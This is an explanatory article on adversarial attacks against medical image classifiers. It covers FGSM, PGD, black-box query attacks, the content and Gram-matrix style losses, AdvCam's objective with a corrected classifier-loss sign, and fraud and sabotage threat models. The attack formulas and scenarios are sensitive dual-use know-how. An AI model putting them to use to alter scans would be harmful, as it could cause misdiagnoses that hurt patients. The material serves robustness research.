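# Style transfer as an adversarial attack on medical image classifiers

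## Medical image classifiers, adversarial examples and style transfer

Neural style transfer redraws one picture with the textures and colours of another. For example, it can give a photograph of a street the brushwork of a painting while keeping the houses. A medical image classifier assigns a scan or clinical photograph to a diagnostic category. Researchers have used style transfer to attack these classifiers, restyling a medical image so that a person still sees the same anatomy and disease but the classifier returns a wrong diagnosis. The restyled images are a type of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model err.

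### From pixels to a diagnosis

Medical image classifiers are typically used to screen chest X-rays for lung disease and to find diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) illustrates the task with CheXNet, a 121-layer chest X-ray model. CheXNet is a convolutional neural network, and both the attack and style transfer depend on how such networks process images.

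The input image is a grid of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. The first layer slides small filters across this grid, each a grid of learned weights that might be three by three. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products, so a filter whose weights resemble a bright-to-dark edge produces a large number wherever the image has such an edge. The resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, or channels, and its output has the shape C × H × W, where C is the number of channels and H and W are the height and width of each map. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function to the maps, such as the common one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the result. Most networks also shrink the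 maps between some layers, so that one position deep in the network summarises a large patch of the original image.

The network condenses its last feature maps into a single vector, and a final layer turns that vector into one score per diagnosis. If the diagnoses are mutually exclusive, a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier picks the most probable diagnosis. Chest X-rays often show several diseases at once, so there each disease usually gets its own probability between 0 and 1, and the developer sets a threshold above which the disease counts as present. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used a threshold of 0.5 to classify one disease and tuned a separate threshold for each disease when classifying fifteen. To cause a wrong diagnosis, an attacker has to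 move a probability across its threshold or make a wrong diagnosis score highest.

Few developers train a whole medical image classifier from scratch, because clinical experts have to label the images, which is slow and expensive, and privacy rules limit sharing. Developers usually use transfer learning instead. They take a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs, replace its last layer with one that outputs diagnoses, and continue the training on medical images. Lee, Wong and Ebadi (2026) did this with five architectures in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Chest X-Ray Classification*, a preprint on tuberculosis screening. They loaded the ImageNet weights, froze all but the last three layers to keep the filters for edges and local regions, and trained those three layers on chest X-rays.

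A classifier built this way still has many filters learned from pictures of dogs and cars. It also shares its architecture with many other classifiers. In *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023) cite Finlayson and colleagues' argument that this lack of variety helps attackers, since one attack may work on several medical systems.

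### Adversarial examples and the pixel bound

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the usual definition. Take an image $x$ with correct diagnosis $y$ and a classifier $f$. The altered image $\hat{x} = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \epsilon .$$

The first condition makes the diagnosis wrong, and the second keeps the altered image within a distance $\epsilon$ (epsilon) of the original. This distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel. In an image with 256 levels of brightness, $\epsilon = 8/255$ therefore lets each pixel change by at most eight levels. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested bounds from 2/255, which they call near-imperceptible, to 32/255, at which the changes are clearly visible.

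An attack may be targeted or untargeted. In Zbrzezny and Grzybowski's example of a photograph of an eye with a cataract, a targeted attack is meant to produce one chosen wrong answer, such as "healthy", while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong answer. With two classes, the two types are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network requires a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. The same calculation can run one step further back, to the pixels. It then gives, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. FGSM discards the size of each of these numbers, keeps the sign, and moves every pixel by the full allowance in the harmful direction:

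$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right).$$

Each pixel changes only slightly, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has about 150,000 values, and the changes to all of them push the classifier's output in the same direction.

The gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it, which is why a single large step can miss. The iterative version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

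$$\hat{x}^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(\hat{x}^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{\hat{x}^t} L(f(\hat{x}^{t}), y)\right)\right).$$

The operator $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ clips any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the nearest limit of the allowed range. A targeted attack minimizes the loss for the chosen wrong label instead of maximizing the loss for the correct one.

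With full access to the network, Curl and colleagues measured a success rate of 91.5% for FGSM and at least 97.7% for the iterative attacks. These figures are useful for little beyond ranking the attacks, because the networks had only their ImageNet weights and no medical training, so many of their answers were almost certainly wrong before the attack. The ranking doesn't always hold either. Pal and colleagues scored classifiers for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, by AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). As expected, PGD, an iterative attack, did more damage than FGSM to a DenseNet, lowering its AUROC from 0.793 to 0.453, compared with 0.499 for FGSM. But a ResNet, another standard architecture, fell only from 0.756 to 0.745 under PGD and to 0.733 under FGSM.

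### A chest X-ray audit in numbers

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, measured how accuracy falls as the bound grows. They took DenseNet121, the architecture CheXNet uses, with ImageNet weights, gave it a new final layer for three classes (COVID-19, other pneumonia, normal), and fine-tuned it on 600 chest X-rays. They then attacked 150 test images, 50 from each class, with the one-step method at 15 values of $\epsilon$ between 0 and 0.3, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness.

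| Bound ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 89.3% |
| 0.021 | 62.0% |
| 0.043 | 64.0% |
| 0.086 | 54.0% |
| 0.150 | 43.3% |
| 0.300 | 34.7% |

Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. At the smallest bound, about five brightness levels out of 255, the classifier's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points, and Gabriel and Yusuf could see no difference between the clean and the altered X-rays. Accuracy fell most on normal images, from 78% to 42%, mostly because the network classified healthy lungs as pneumonia. Accuracy on COVID-19 images fell from 100% to 72%.

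The collapse in accuracy is real, but its exact size is uncertain. With 150 images, the 95% interval around 62.0% runs from 54.2% to 69.8%, which also explains why accuracy seems to recover slightly at 0.043. A second table in the paper gives 61.3% for the same condition, a difference of one image. The network had reached 100% accuracy on its 600 training images, and Gabriel and Yusuf suggest it may have overfitted. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues warn that robustness assessments in this field vary widely with the dataset and other choices. The gap between the DenseNet and the ResNet in the atelectasis test fits that warning.

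Gabriel and Yusuf's suggestion that deployed systems may already be operating in the "adversarial danger zone" does not follow from the fact that scanner calibration and JPEG compression also change pixels by around 2%. A gradient attack does damage because it changes pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and there is no reason to expect a scanner's errors to take that direction. Zhang and colleagues distinguish adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst change within the bound, from probabilistic robustness, which is the share of randomly drawn changes that leave the classifier's answer correct. Probabilistic robustness can also be poor, but Gabriel and Yusuf's audit did not measure it. In Zhang and colleagues' test on slides of colorectal tissue, a network with 90.68% accuracy on clean images kept the correct answer with a probability of between 62.84% and 76.83% under shifts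 of brightness.

### Who could alter an image, and with what access

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, what they know about the classifier, and what they can change. Without one, a figure such as 62.0% is hard to interpret, because it may depend on access that only the development team has.

The medical literature discusses fraud more concretely than any other motive. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski recount two scenarios from Finlayson and colleagues. In the first, official guidelines oblige an insurer to pay for a certain operation whenever a patient has diabetic retinopathy. The insurer cannot change the guidelines, but it could reduce the number of operations by adding noise to photographs that are only slightly positive. It would need access to the digital files before the classifier receives them. In the second, an eye doctor fixes an adversarial pattern to the camera lens, and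 an outside company's software then labels every patient as positive. The doctor needs the camera and a pattern that works on any image, but does not have to alter stored files.

A saboteur would need access to the hospital's systems. Pal and colleagues write that an intruder could tamper with imaging data before the classifier runs, within the image-processing infrastructure, or in transit between systems. They expect this risk to grow as hospitals connect classifiers to their image archives and to cloud services. The intruder could suppress the detection of a disease or cause false alarms, and could disrupt the order in which radiologists see patients even where a radiologist makes the final diagnosis. The researchers discuss these attacks, like the fraud scenarios, as possibilities and do not report that any have occurred.

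The third motive is testing. A developer or auditor attacks a classifier to find its failures before they affect patients, which Pal and colleagues say is the purpose of their work. Developers also have the most access to the classifier. An attacker with white-box access, which FGSM and PGD require, knows the classifier's architecture, weights and gradients. Gabriel and Yusuf worked in this setting and concede that it may overstate the risk in practice.

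In the black-box setting, the attacker has none of this. One option is to build or download a similar network, attack that surrogate with full access, and hope that the altered image also fools the real classifier, a property called transferability. Transferred attacks tend to be weaker, so Lee and colleagues, who used a DenseNet121 as their surrogate, raised $\epsilon$ from 0.02 to 0.05 to compensate. The other option is to send images to the classifier and use its outputs to guide the attack. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) regard query access as the realistic case for a deployed medical system, and they tried two such attacks on chest X-ray models. SPSA makes small random changes to the image and estimates a harmful direction from those that shift the output most. The Boundary Attack starts with a change large enough to flip the diagnosis, then shrinks it step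 by step while keeping the diagnosis flipped. With 80 queries per image, the Boundary Attack lowered the AUROC of the worst-affected model by 0.12.

### Neural style transfer

Style transfer began as a problem in computer graphics. According to the review *Neural Style Transfer* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2017), earlier programs either imitated one particular style, such as watercolour, or had to learn from pairs of pictures before and after stylisation, and such pairs are rarely available. Gatys and colleagues removed both restrictions in two papers from 2015 and 2016. They used VGG-19, a convolutional network already trained to classify photographs, without training it further.

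The style transfer method of Gatys and colleagues combines two ideas. Mahendran and Vedaldi had shown how to roughly recover a picture from its feature maps by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network produces the same maps. Gatys and colleagues had themselves found that a texture can be described by how strongly the channels of a layer respond together, summed over the whole image. This description can capture that blue tends to occur with curved strokes, for example, but not where in the picture they are.

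To stylise a photograph, the method runs it through VGG-19 and stores the feature maps from a deep layer, which represent its content. It runs the painting through the same network and stores channel statistics from several layers, which represent its style. It then passes a third image, initially pure noise, through the network and computes a weighted sum of that image's distances from the photograph's content and the painting's style. The method backpropagates this loss through the frozen network to the pixels, adjusts them slightly, and repeats the process until the image combines the photograph's layout with the painting's colours and textures. The method is slow because every new picture needs its own optimisation, so later researchers trained networks to stylise an image in a single pass.

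Like PGD, style transfer keeps the network fixed and uses the gradient to change the image. To turn it into an attack, one replaces the photograph with a medical image (the original image), chooses a style image to supply texture and colour, and adds a third term, the classifier loss, which falls as the diagnostic model under attack moves towards a wrong answer. That model, the target classifier, may be a different network from the feature extractor, often VGG-19, that measures content and style. Ordinary stylisation has no classifier loss and succeeds if the picture looks right. Bounded-noise attacks do have one, but they keep the image close to the original by capping the change to each pixel. The basic style attack has no cap, so it may alter the brightness or grain of a whole lung by far more than eight levels, provided that the feature maps stay near those of the original. Such a coherent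 change can look more like the effect of a different scanner than faint static does; Pal and colleagues point out that a numerically small change need not be plausible for a radiograph. However, a small $\epsilon$ gives some assurance that the disease is still visible. Without it, someone has to check that a competent clinician would still give the altered image its original diagnosis, a condition known as label preservation. This check is especially important because clinicians often rely partly on texture and colour to make a diagnosis.

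## The content, style and classifier losses

A style attack involves three images and up to two networks. The original image is $x$, the style image is $s$, and $\hat{x}$ is the altered image, whose pixels the optimisation adjusts. At layer $l$, the feature extractor has $N_l$ channels, and each channel's map has $M_l$ positions (its height times its width). The maps form an $N_l \times M_l$ matrix with one row per channel and one column per position. This matrix is $P^l$ for the original image, $S^l$ for the style image and $F^l$ for the altered image. The content and style losses both compare these matrices, and only the classifier loss uses the target classifier.

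### The content loss

The content loss is half the squared distance between the features of the altered image and those of the original:

$$L_{content} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left(F^l_{ij} - P^l_{ij}\right)^2 .$$

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, computed the content loss at a single layer of VGG-19, conv4_2, which is the second convolutional layer in the fourth block. They had examined what each layer retains by reconstructing an image from its feature maps alone. Reconstructions from the first three blocks reproduced the pixels almost perfectly. Those from the fourth and fifth blocks kept the objects and their arrangement but lost the exact pixel values. A content loss at an early layer would therefore preserve the textures that style transfer has to replace.

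For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, conv4_2 produces 512 maps of 28 by 28 positions, or about 400,000 values. The content loss adds up the squared differences in these values regardless of how they are spread. Shifting four values by 0.1 each gives a loss of ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02, the same as shifting one value by 0.2. In a chest X-ray, the first pattern might come from a slight change in exposure and the second from a small nodule fading. A low content loss limits the total change in the features, but the detail a radiologist needs may still be missing.

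### The Gram matrix and the style loss

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, captured texture in a Gram matrix. Each entry multiplies two channels position by position and sums the products:

$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{M_l} F^l_{ik}F^l_{jk} .$$

A large entry means that channels $i$ and $j$ tend to respond strongly in the same places. The diagonal entries measure how strongly each channel responds overall. If $A^l$ is the Gram matrix of the style image, the style loss is

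$$L_{style} = \sum_l w_l \, \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij} - A^l_{ij}\right)^2 ,$$

where $w_l$ is the weight of layer $l$.

A layer with two channels and four positions is enough to show what the Gram matrix discards. Suppose the first channel responds at positions 1 and 3 and the second at positions 2 and 4:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

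The top-left entry is 1×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 2. The off-diagonal entries are zero because the two channels never respond at the same position.

Swapping the two rows changes all eight values by 1, so the content loss is 8/2 = 4. The Gram matrix is still [[2,0],[0,2]], so the style loss between the two versions is 0. In this example, the swap has the same effect as shifting the whole pattern by one position, and any reordering of the columns leaves the Gram matrix unchanged because the sum over $k$ gives the same total in any order. Swapping channels can change the matrix in other cases. If the first channel had responded at three positions and the second at one, the swap would have changed the diagonal from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3.

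Multiplying every feature by 1.1 moves four values from 1 to 1.1, giving a content loss of only 0.02. It also raises the diagonal entries of the Gram matrix from 2 to 2.42, so the squared differences add up to 2 × 0.42² = 0.3528 before any normalisation. The content loss therefore penalises the shift heavily and the change in strength very little, while the style loss penalises only the change in strength.

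Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, showed that the style loss measures how far the features of two images differ in distribution. They treated each column of the feature matrix as one sample, so a 14 by 14 map gives 196 samples. By expanding the squared Gram difference, they showed that it equals, up to a constant factor, a standard measure of this distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, with the kernel $k(a,b) = (a^{T}b)^2$. The style loss thus compares two sets of feature vectors and ignores where in the image each vector came from. Li and colleagues also obtained good stylisations by matching only each channel's mean and standard deviation, the same statistics that adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) transfers.

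The quadratic kernel is sensitive only to second-order statistics, which are averages of products of two features. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) illustrates this limit by replacing every feature with its negative, which leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. In the toy example, this flip would give a style loss of 0 and a content loss of 8. It can't happen in feature maps whose negative values the network has already set to zero. But the paper also reports that Gatys and colleagues' method works much worse on a version of VGG-19 with batch normalisation, which centres features on zero, and suggests that this centring is a major reason. This could matter when a medical classifier serves as its own feature extractor, since DenseNets and ResNets contain batch normalisation layers. The choice of network also affected the texture experiments of Gatys and colleagues, where a network resembling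 the older AlexNet produced poorer textures than VGG-19, and VGG-19 with random weights failed altogether.

Because Gram matrices ignore position, matching them can put texture in the wrong part of an image. Luan, Paris and colleagues call this "spillover" in *Deep Photo Style Transfer* (2017). If the style photograph contains more buildings and less sky than the original, matching one Gram matrix for the whole picture can put building texture in the sky. They corrected this by segmenting both images and comparing a separate Gram matrix for each type of region. In a chest X-ray, the same mechanism could give lung tissue some of the texture of the ribs or heart, which could matter a great deal if the lung's texture is the sign of disease.

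A small Gram difference is also a poor guide to whether two textures look alike to people. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) computed Gram matrices for 5,640 photographs of textures that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as "striped" and "blotchy". They grouped the photographs into 47 clusters by Gram distance and measured how much information a photograph's cluster gave about its human category. Perfect agreement would have given about 5.5 bits. Across 12 networks, the best layer gave about 2.7 bits. This figure depends partly on the clustering method and comes from everyday textures, so it doesn't apply directly to radiographs. It is still a reason not to treat a low style loss as a measure of what a radiologist would see.

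### Layers and normalisation

For the style loss, Gatys and colleagues used the first convolutional layer of each of VGG-19's five blocks, conv1_1 to conv5_1, and weighted each by 1/5. Early layers capture colour and fine grain, and including deeper layers makes the optimisation match larger structures too. In a medical image, the deeper layers are riskier because the structures they match may be large enough to count as lesions.

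Published versions of the style loss differ in what they divide by. *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (2016) divides every Gram entry by channels × height × width before taking the squared difference. The code in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) does the same, then averages the squared differences instead of summing them. The table gives each version's multiplier for the sum of squared Gram differences, along with its style loss when all the features in the toy example grow by 10%.

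| Version | Factor | Style loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 1 | 0.3528 |
| Luan and colleagues | 1/(2N²) | 0.0441 |
| de Paolis and colleagues | 1/(4MN²) | 0.0055 |
| *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* | 1/(N²M²) | 0.0055 |
| Gatys and colleagues | 1/(4N²M²) | 0.0014 |
| *Dive into Deep Learning* | 1/(N⁴M²) | 0.0014 |

The two ties occur only because the layer is so small. In a real network, the factors differ widely. For a 224 by 224 image, conv1_1 has 50,176 positions, and Luan and colleagues' factor is about five billion times that of Gatys and colleagues. At conv5_1, with 196 positions, it is about 77,000 times as large. Changing the formula therefore changes both the size of the style loss and the relative influence of the layers, so a weight copied from one paper has a different effect in another paper's formula.

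Image size matters for the same reason. If the toy pattern were twice as wide, with eight positions instead of four, its texture would be the same but its raw Gram matrix would double to [[4,0],[0,4]]. Dividing by channels × height × width gives 0.25 on the diagonal in both cases. Without this division, using a style image and an original of different resolutions would produce a style loss from the difference in size alone.

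### Stylisation without a classifier loss

Ordinary style transfer minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses,

$$L = \alpha L_{content} + \beta L_{style} .$$

This expression does not include the target classifier. Both losses use the fixed feature extractor, so the gradient that alters the pixels contains no information about the diagnosis. If a hospital replaced its classifier, the optimisation would produce the same image. The stylised image may cause a wrong diagnosis, but the optimisation is not designed to produce one.

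Izadyyazdanabadi, Belykh and colleagues used this design for a benign medical purpose in *Fluorescence Image Histology Pattern Transformation Using Image Style Transfer* (2019). They restyled grey microscope images taken during brain tumour surgery to resemble the pink and purple stained slides that pathologists know better. They took 100 images from 15 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and used one stained slide from another patient as the style image. The content layer was conv4_2, and the style layers came from the same five blocks that Gatys and colleagues used.

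Five neurosurgeons then compared each restyled image with its original. On average, they judged that 84 of the 100 had both fewer artefacts and more visible structures. But three of the images had lost critical structures, four had gained artefacts or false structures, and two had both faults. The optimisation was not designed to remove diagnostic features, but it sometimes did so even with a content loss. The study had no target classifier, so it did not measure how often one would misclassify such images. The surgeons rated image quality and made no diagnoses, so the study also gives no rate of misdiagnosis. However, the nine failures show that the content loss alone does not ensure that an image keeps its correct label.

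A classifier could plausibly err by accident because the statistics that style transfer changes also carry information about the class. Gatys and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the Gram matrices of VGG-19's last pooling layer, which discard spatial arrangement. The correct object was among its five highest-scoring answers for 87.7% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Style can therefore help a classifier as well as mislead it, and *Dermoscopic Image Classification with Neural Style Transfer* (2021) uses the same content and style losses to classify magnified photographs of skin lesions.

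An attacker can make a desired error more likely without adding a classifier loss by choosing the style image carefully. *Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (2022) describes an attack that takes its style image from the incorrect class the attacker wants the classifier to predict. The attack minimises the style loss between the altered image and that style image, with no explicit bound on the size of the change. The style loss does not measure whether the classifier's prediction has changed. An attacker could also make many stylised versions and keep the ones that fool the classifier, using its predictions to select images but not to generate them.

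### Adding a classifier loss

The second design adds the classifier loss. The gradient now depends partly on the classifier, so the optimisation searches for a texture that is both close to the style image and likely to cause an error. The success rate therefore measures how often a deliberate search finds a failure, whereas without the classifier loss it measures how often the classifier fails on images restyled for other reasons.

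AdvCam, short for Adversarial Camouflage, is a full example of the second design. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR as a way to disguise large adversarial changes as natural textures, such as stains on a traffic sign. In AdvCam, the altered image minimizes

$$L = (L_{style} + L_{content} + L_{smooth}) + \lambda L_{classifier} .$$

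The number $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the weight of the classifier loss relative to the other three. The equation shows no separate weights for those three, but Duan and colleagues say they kept all the other parameters at the values used in Luan and colleagues' photographic method. Their content formula leaves out the factor of ½, so swapping the rows in the toy example would give a content loss of 8 instead of 4. Their style formula leaves out the factor of 1/(4N²M²). The choice of layers is slightly unclear, because the definition of the style loss uses all the convolutional layers, while the description of the experiments refers to Luan and colleagues' layers, conv1_1 to conv5_1.

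Duan and colleagues also let the attacker draw a mask around part of the image, and their method restores the pixels outside the mask to their original values after every step. They treat the content loss as optional when the masked region contains nothing in particular, such as a patch of blank wall. Leaving out the content loss would be hard to justify for an image of a lung or retina, where almost any region may contain a sign of disease. Some attacks, such as tAdv, have no content loss.

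The smoothness loss, which is also known as total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{smooth} = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\hat{x}_{i,j}-\hat{x}_{i+1,j})^2 + (\hat{x}_{i,j}-\hat{x}_{i,j+1})^2} .$$

If a pixel has a value of 100 and its two neighbours have values of 103 and 104, it contributes √(9 + 16) = 5. The equation in the paper takes the neighbours from the original image, but according to the text, the term reduces variation between adjacent pixels of the altered image, so the version above is presumably the intended one. The term suppresses isolated speckles. Duan and colleagues recommend it mainly for patterns that an attacker will print and photograph, because cameras capture smooth patterns more accurately. On a scan, it could blur fine lines and small calcifications that clinicians need to see.

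### The sign of the classifier loss

Let $p_y$ be the target classifier's probability for the correct diagnosis $y$, and $p_t$ its probability for the wrong diagnosis $t$ that the attacker wants. In the conference version of *Adversarial Camouflage*, equation 6 gives the classifier loss as $\log p_t$ for a targeted attack and $-\log p_y$ for an untargeted one. Both signs are the wrong way round for a quantity to be minimized. If an attack succeeds in raising $p_t$ from 0.1 to 0.9, $\log p_t$ rises from −2.30 to −0.11, so minimizing it would push the image away from the desired error. The untargeted formula is the ordinary training loss for the correct label, and minimizing it would make the classifier more accurate on that image. For minimization, the correct form is

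$$L_{classifier} = \begin{cases} -\log p_t(\hat{x}) & \text{for a targeted attack,}\\ \log p_y(\hat{x}) & \text{for an untargeted attack.}\end{cases}$$

The preprint gives the correct untargeted formula. Its targeted formula, $-\log p_t + \log p_y$, also has the right signs and includes a term that lowers the probability of the correct class. The error in the conference version is almost certainly a notation error, since optimising with reversed signs would be very unlikely to produce the successful attacks that the paper reports.

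The correct versions still behave differently once the attack has succeeded. The term $-\log p_t$ can't fall below zero, and its gradient with respect to the classifier's scores shrinks toward zero as $p_t$ approaches 1, so the other losses can then improve the image's appearance. The term $\log p_y$ has no lower limit, and it keeps pushing down the score of the correct diagnosis at almost full strength even after the classifier gives a wrong answer. The preprint's targeted loss has no lower limit either, because the softmax denominators cancel and leave the raw score of $y$ minus the raw score of $t$. With these two losses, an attacker who doesn't stop once the diagnosis flips may spoil the image for no benefit.

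AdvCam's formula assumes a softmax, so it would need a small change for a chest X-ray model that gives each disease its own probability $p$. The natural choice is to minimize $-\log(1-p)$ to hide a disease and $-\log p$ to create a false alarm.

Duan and colleagues call their classifier loss an "adversarial loss", but *Histopathological Stain Transfer using Style Transfer Network with Adversarial Loss* (2020) uses the term for a loss that comes from a discriminator. The discriminator is a second network trained to distinguish restyled tissue images from real ones with the desired stain. Its loss makes the restyled images look authentic and isn't used to attack a diagnosis.

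The term "content loss" can also mislead. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) generates images to make a classifier more robust, and like AdvCam, it uses a weighted sum of style, content and classification losses. But its content loss mixes in content from an image of the wrong class, while AdvCam's keeps the altered image close to the original. Unlike AdvCam, *Stylized Adversarial Defense* also limits the total change with a budget $\epsilon$.

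### What Duan and colleagues tested

All of AdvCam's experiments used everyday objects and scenes, not medical images. For their main tests, Duan and colleagues attacked one VGG-19 network and tested the resulting images on another that they had trained separately on ImageNet. They call this a grey-box setting because the attacker knows the architecture but not the exact weights.

Their ablation, a test that adds or removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, compared three versions of the loss, all with $\lambda$ at 2,000 and all including the classifier loss. The first used only the style loss for camouflage, the second added the content loss, and the third also added the smoothness loss. The content loss visibly helped to preserve a traffic sign but made little difference to a table lamp. The smoothness loss gave slightly smoother surfaces. This part of the ablation consists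 of a few example pictures, with no success rates or human ratings for the three versions. The pictures support the claim that the content loss can help, but they do not show how often it helps or how much it weakens the attack.

The evidence on $\lambda$ is more substantial. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 50 categories, Duan and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 10,000 and the side of the altered square from 40 to 120 pixels. Raising $\lambda$ increased the success rate by up to 20%. Enlarging the square, which gave the attacker up to nine times as many pixels to alter, increased it by up to 40%. Untargeted attacks were much easier than targeted ones. The style images and the positions of the squares were random, which Duan and colleagues acknowledge may have reduced both the success rate and the quality of the camouflage. The range of $\lambda$ depends on the scales of the other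 losses, so it wouldn't transfer to a medical attack with a different normalisation.

To test whether people notice the changes, Duan and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 150 photographs from five categories, including backpacks, cannons and mailboxes. For AdvCam, they took the style image from the same category as the original and raised $\lambda$ in steps until the attack worked. They compared AdvCam with PGD, the bounded-noise attack, at $\epsilon = 16/255$, and with adversarial patches, which cover part of the object with a conspicuous pattern. AdvCam succeeded on 122 of the 150 photographs, PGD on 132 and the patches on 101. They removed the failures, then asked 130 people recruited online whether individual images looked "natural and realistic", and collected 1,953 judgements.

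| Attack | Successful images | Judged natural and realistic |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCam | 122 | 80.7% ± 1.53 |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 132 | 77.3% ± 1.53 |
| Adversarial patch | 101 | 19.0% ± 1.68 |

AdvCam's images clearly looked more natural than the patches, but its 3.4-point lead over PGD is much less certain. If the ± values are standard errors, as the number of judgements suggests, the lead is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Duan and colleagues claim only that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD, even though AdvCam does not limit the size of its changes, and the data support that claim.

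The study also lacked unaltered photographs, so we can't tell whether 80.7% is close to what they would have scored or well below it. It excluded failed attacks, so the three scores come from different sets of photographs, which may have favoured one method over another. Participants judged only whether each image looked natural, not whether it still showed the same object. A restyled X-ray could look natural to them even if it had lost the shadow on which a radiologist would base the diagnosis.

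## How the iterations trade style against content

A style attack usually starts from the original image and lowers a weighted sum of losses in small steps. *Style Transfer* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, still gives such a sum as the basic objective of stylisation. The balance between style and content depends on the weights, and also on the size and number of the steps, the starting point and the style image.

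### The first step

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the derivative of the content loss with respect to the features. For every feature that the network has not set to zero, it is simply the difference between the altered image and the original:

$$\frac{\partial L_{content}}{\partial F^l_{ij}} = F^l_{ij} - P^l_{ij} .$$

At the start the altered image is the original, so this difference is zero everywhere. The content loss has no gradient, and the first step follows the style and classifier losses alone. Doubling the content weight would not change that step at all. (A smoothness loss, if the attack has one, does act from the start, because no real scan is perfectly smooth.)

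After the first step, the features differ from those of the original image, and the content loss begins to pull each feature back in proportion to how far it has moved. The pull of the style loss usually weakens over the same steps, because its gradient depends on the gap between the two Gram matrices, which is shrinking. The image keeps changing until the two pulls balance or the attacker stops the run.

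The content loss protects fine detail more strongly when it is measured at an earlier layer. Gatys and colleagues stylised one photograph twice with the same weights, measuring content at conv2_2 and then at conv4_2. With the earlier layer, the photograph kept its fine structure and the painting's texture seemed to lie on top of it. With the deeper layer, the photograph's edges and colours changed to suit the painting. An attack that uses a deeper content layer can therefore change more of the image's fine detail.

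### A toy model

A model with a single variable makes the balance easier to see. Its numbers are purely illustrative and describe no real classifier. Let $x = 0$ be the original image and $x = 1$ an image with the full style, and minimise

$$\frac{a}{2}x^2 + \frac{b}{2}(x-1)^2 ,$$

where $a$ is the content weight and $b$ the style weight. The classifier gives the wrong diagnosis once $x$ exceeds 0.08, the decision boundary. At any point, the content term pulls back with strength $ax$ and the style term pulls forward with strength $b(1-x)$. Each step moves $x$ by the step size times the difference between the two. With $a = 10$, $b = 1$ and a step size of 0.05, the run begins as follows.

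| Steps taken | x | Pull back (content) | Pull forward (style) | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.0500 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.500 | 0.950 | +0.0225 |
| 2 | 0.0725 | 0.725 | 0.928 | +0.0101 |
| 3 | 0.0826 | 0.826 | 0.917 | +0.0046 |

The image crosses the boundary at the third step. By then the style pull has barely changed, and the moves shrink almost entirely because the content pull has grown. If the iterations continue, $x$ settles where the two pulls are equal, at $b/(a+b) = 1/11$, or about 0.091.

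When the content weight is raised to 20, the first step still takes $x$ to 0.05, but the second lowers it slightly to 0.0475, and it settles at 1/21, or about 0.048. The diagnosis never changes, however long the run lasts.

Adding a classifier term to the objective can make this attack succeed. The term $-x$ gives a constant forward push of 1, which moves the resting point to 2/21, or about 0.095, beyond the boundary. If the term has a weight $c$, the resting point is $(1+c)/21$, so any $c$ above 0.68 is enough. An attacker who can see the classifier's output can raise the weight until the diagnosis flips, without knowing this threshold in advance, as Duan and colleagues did with $\lambda$ in AdvCam.

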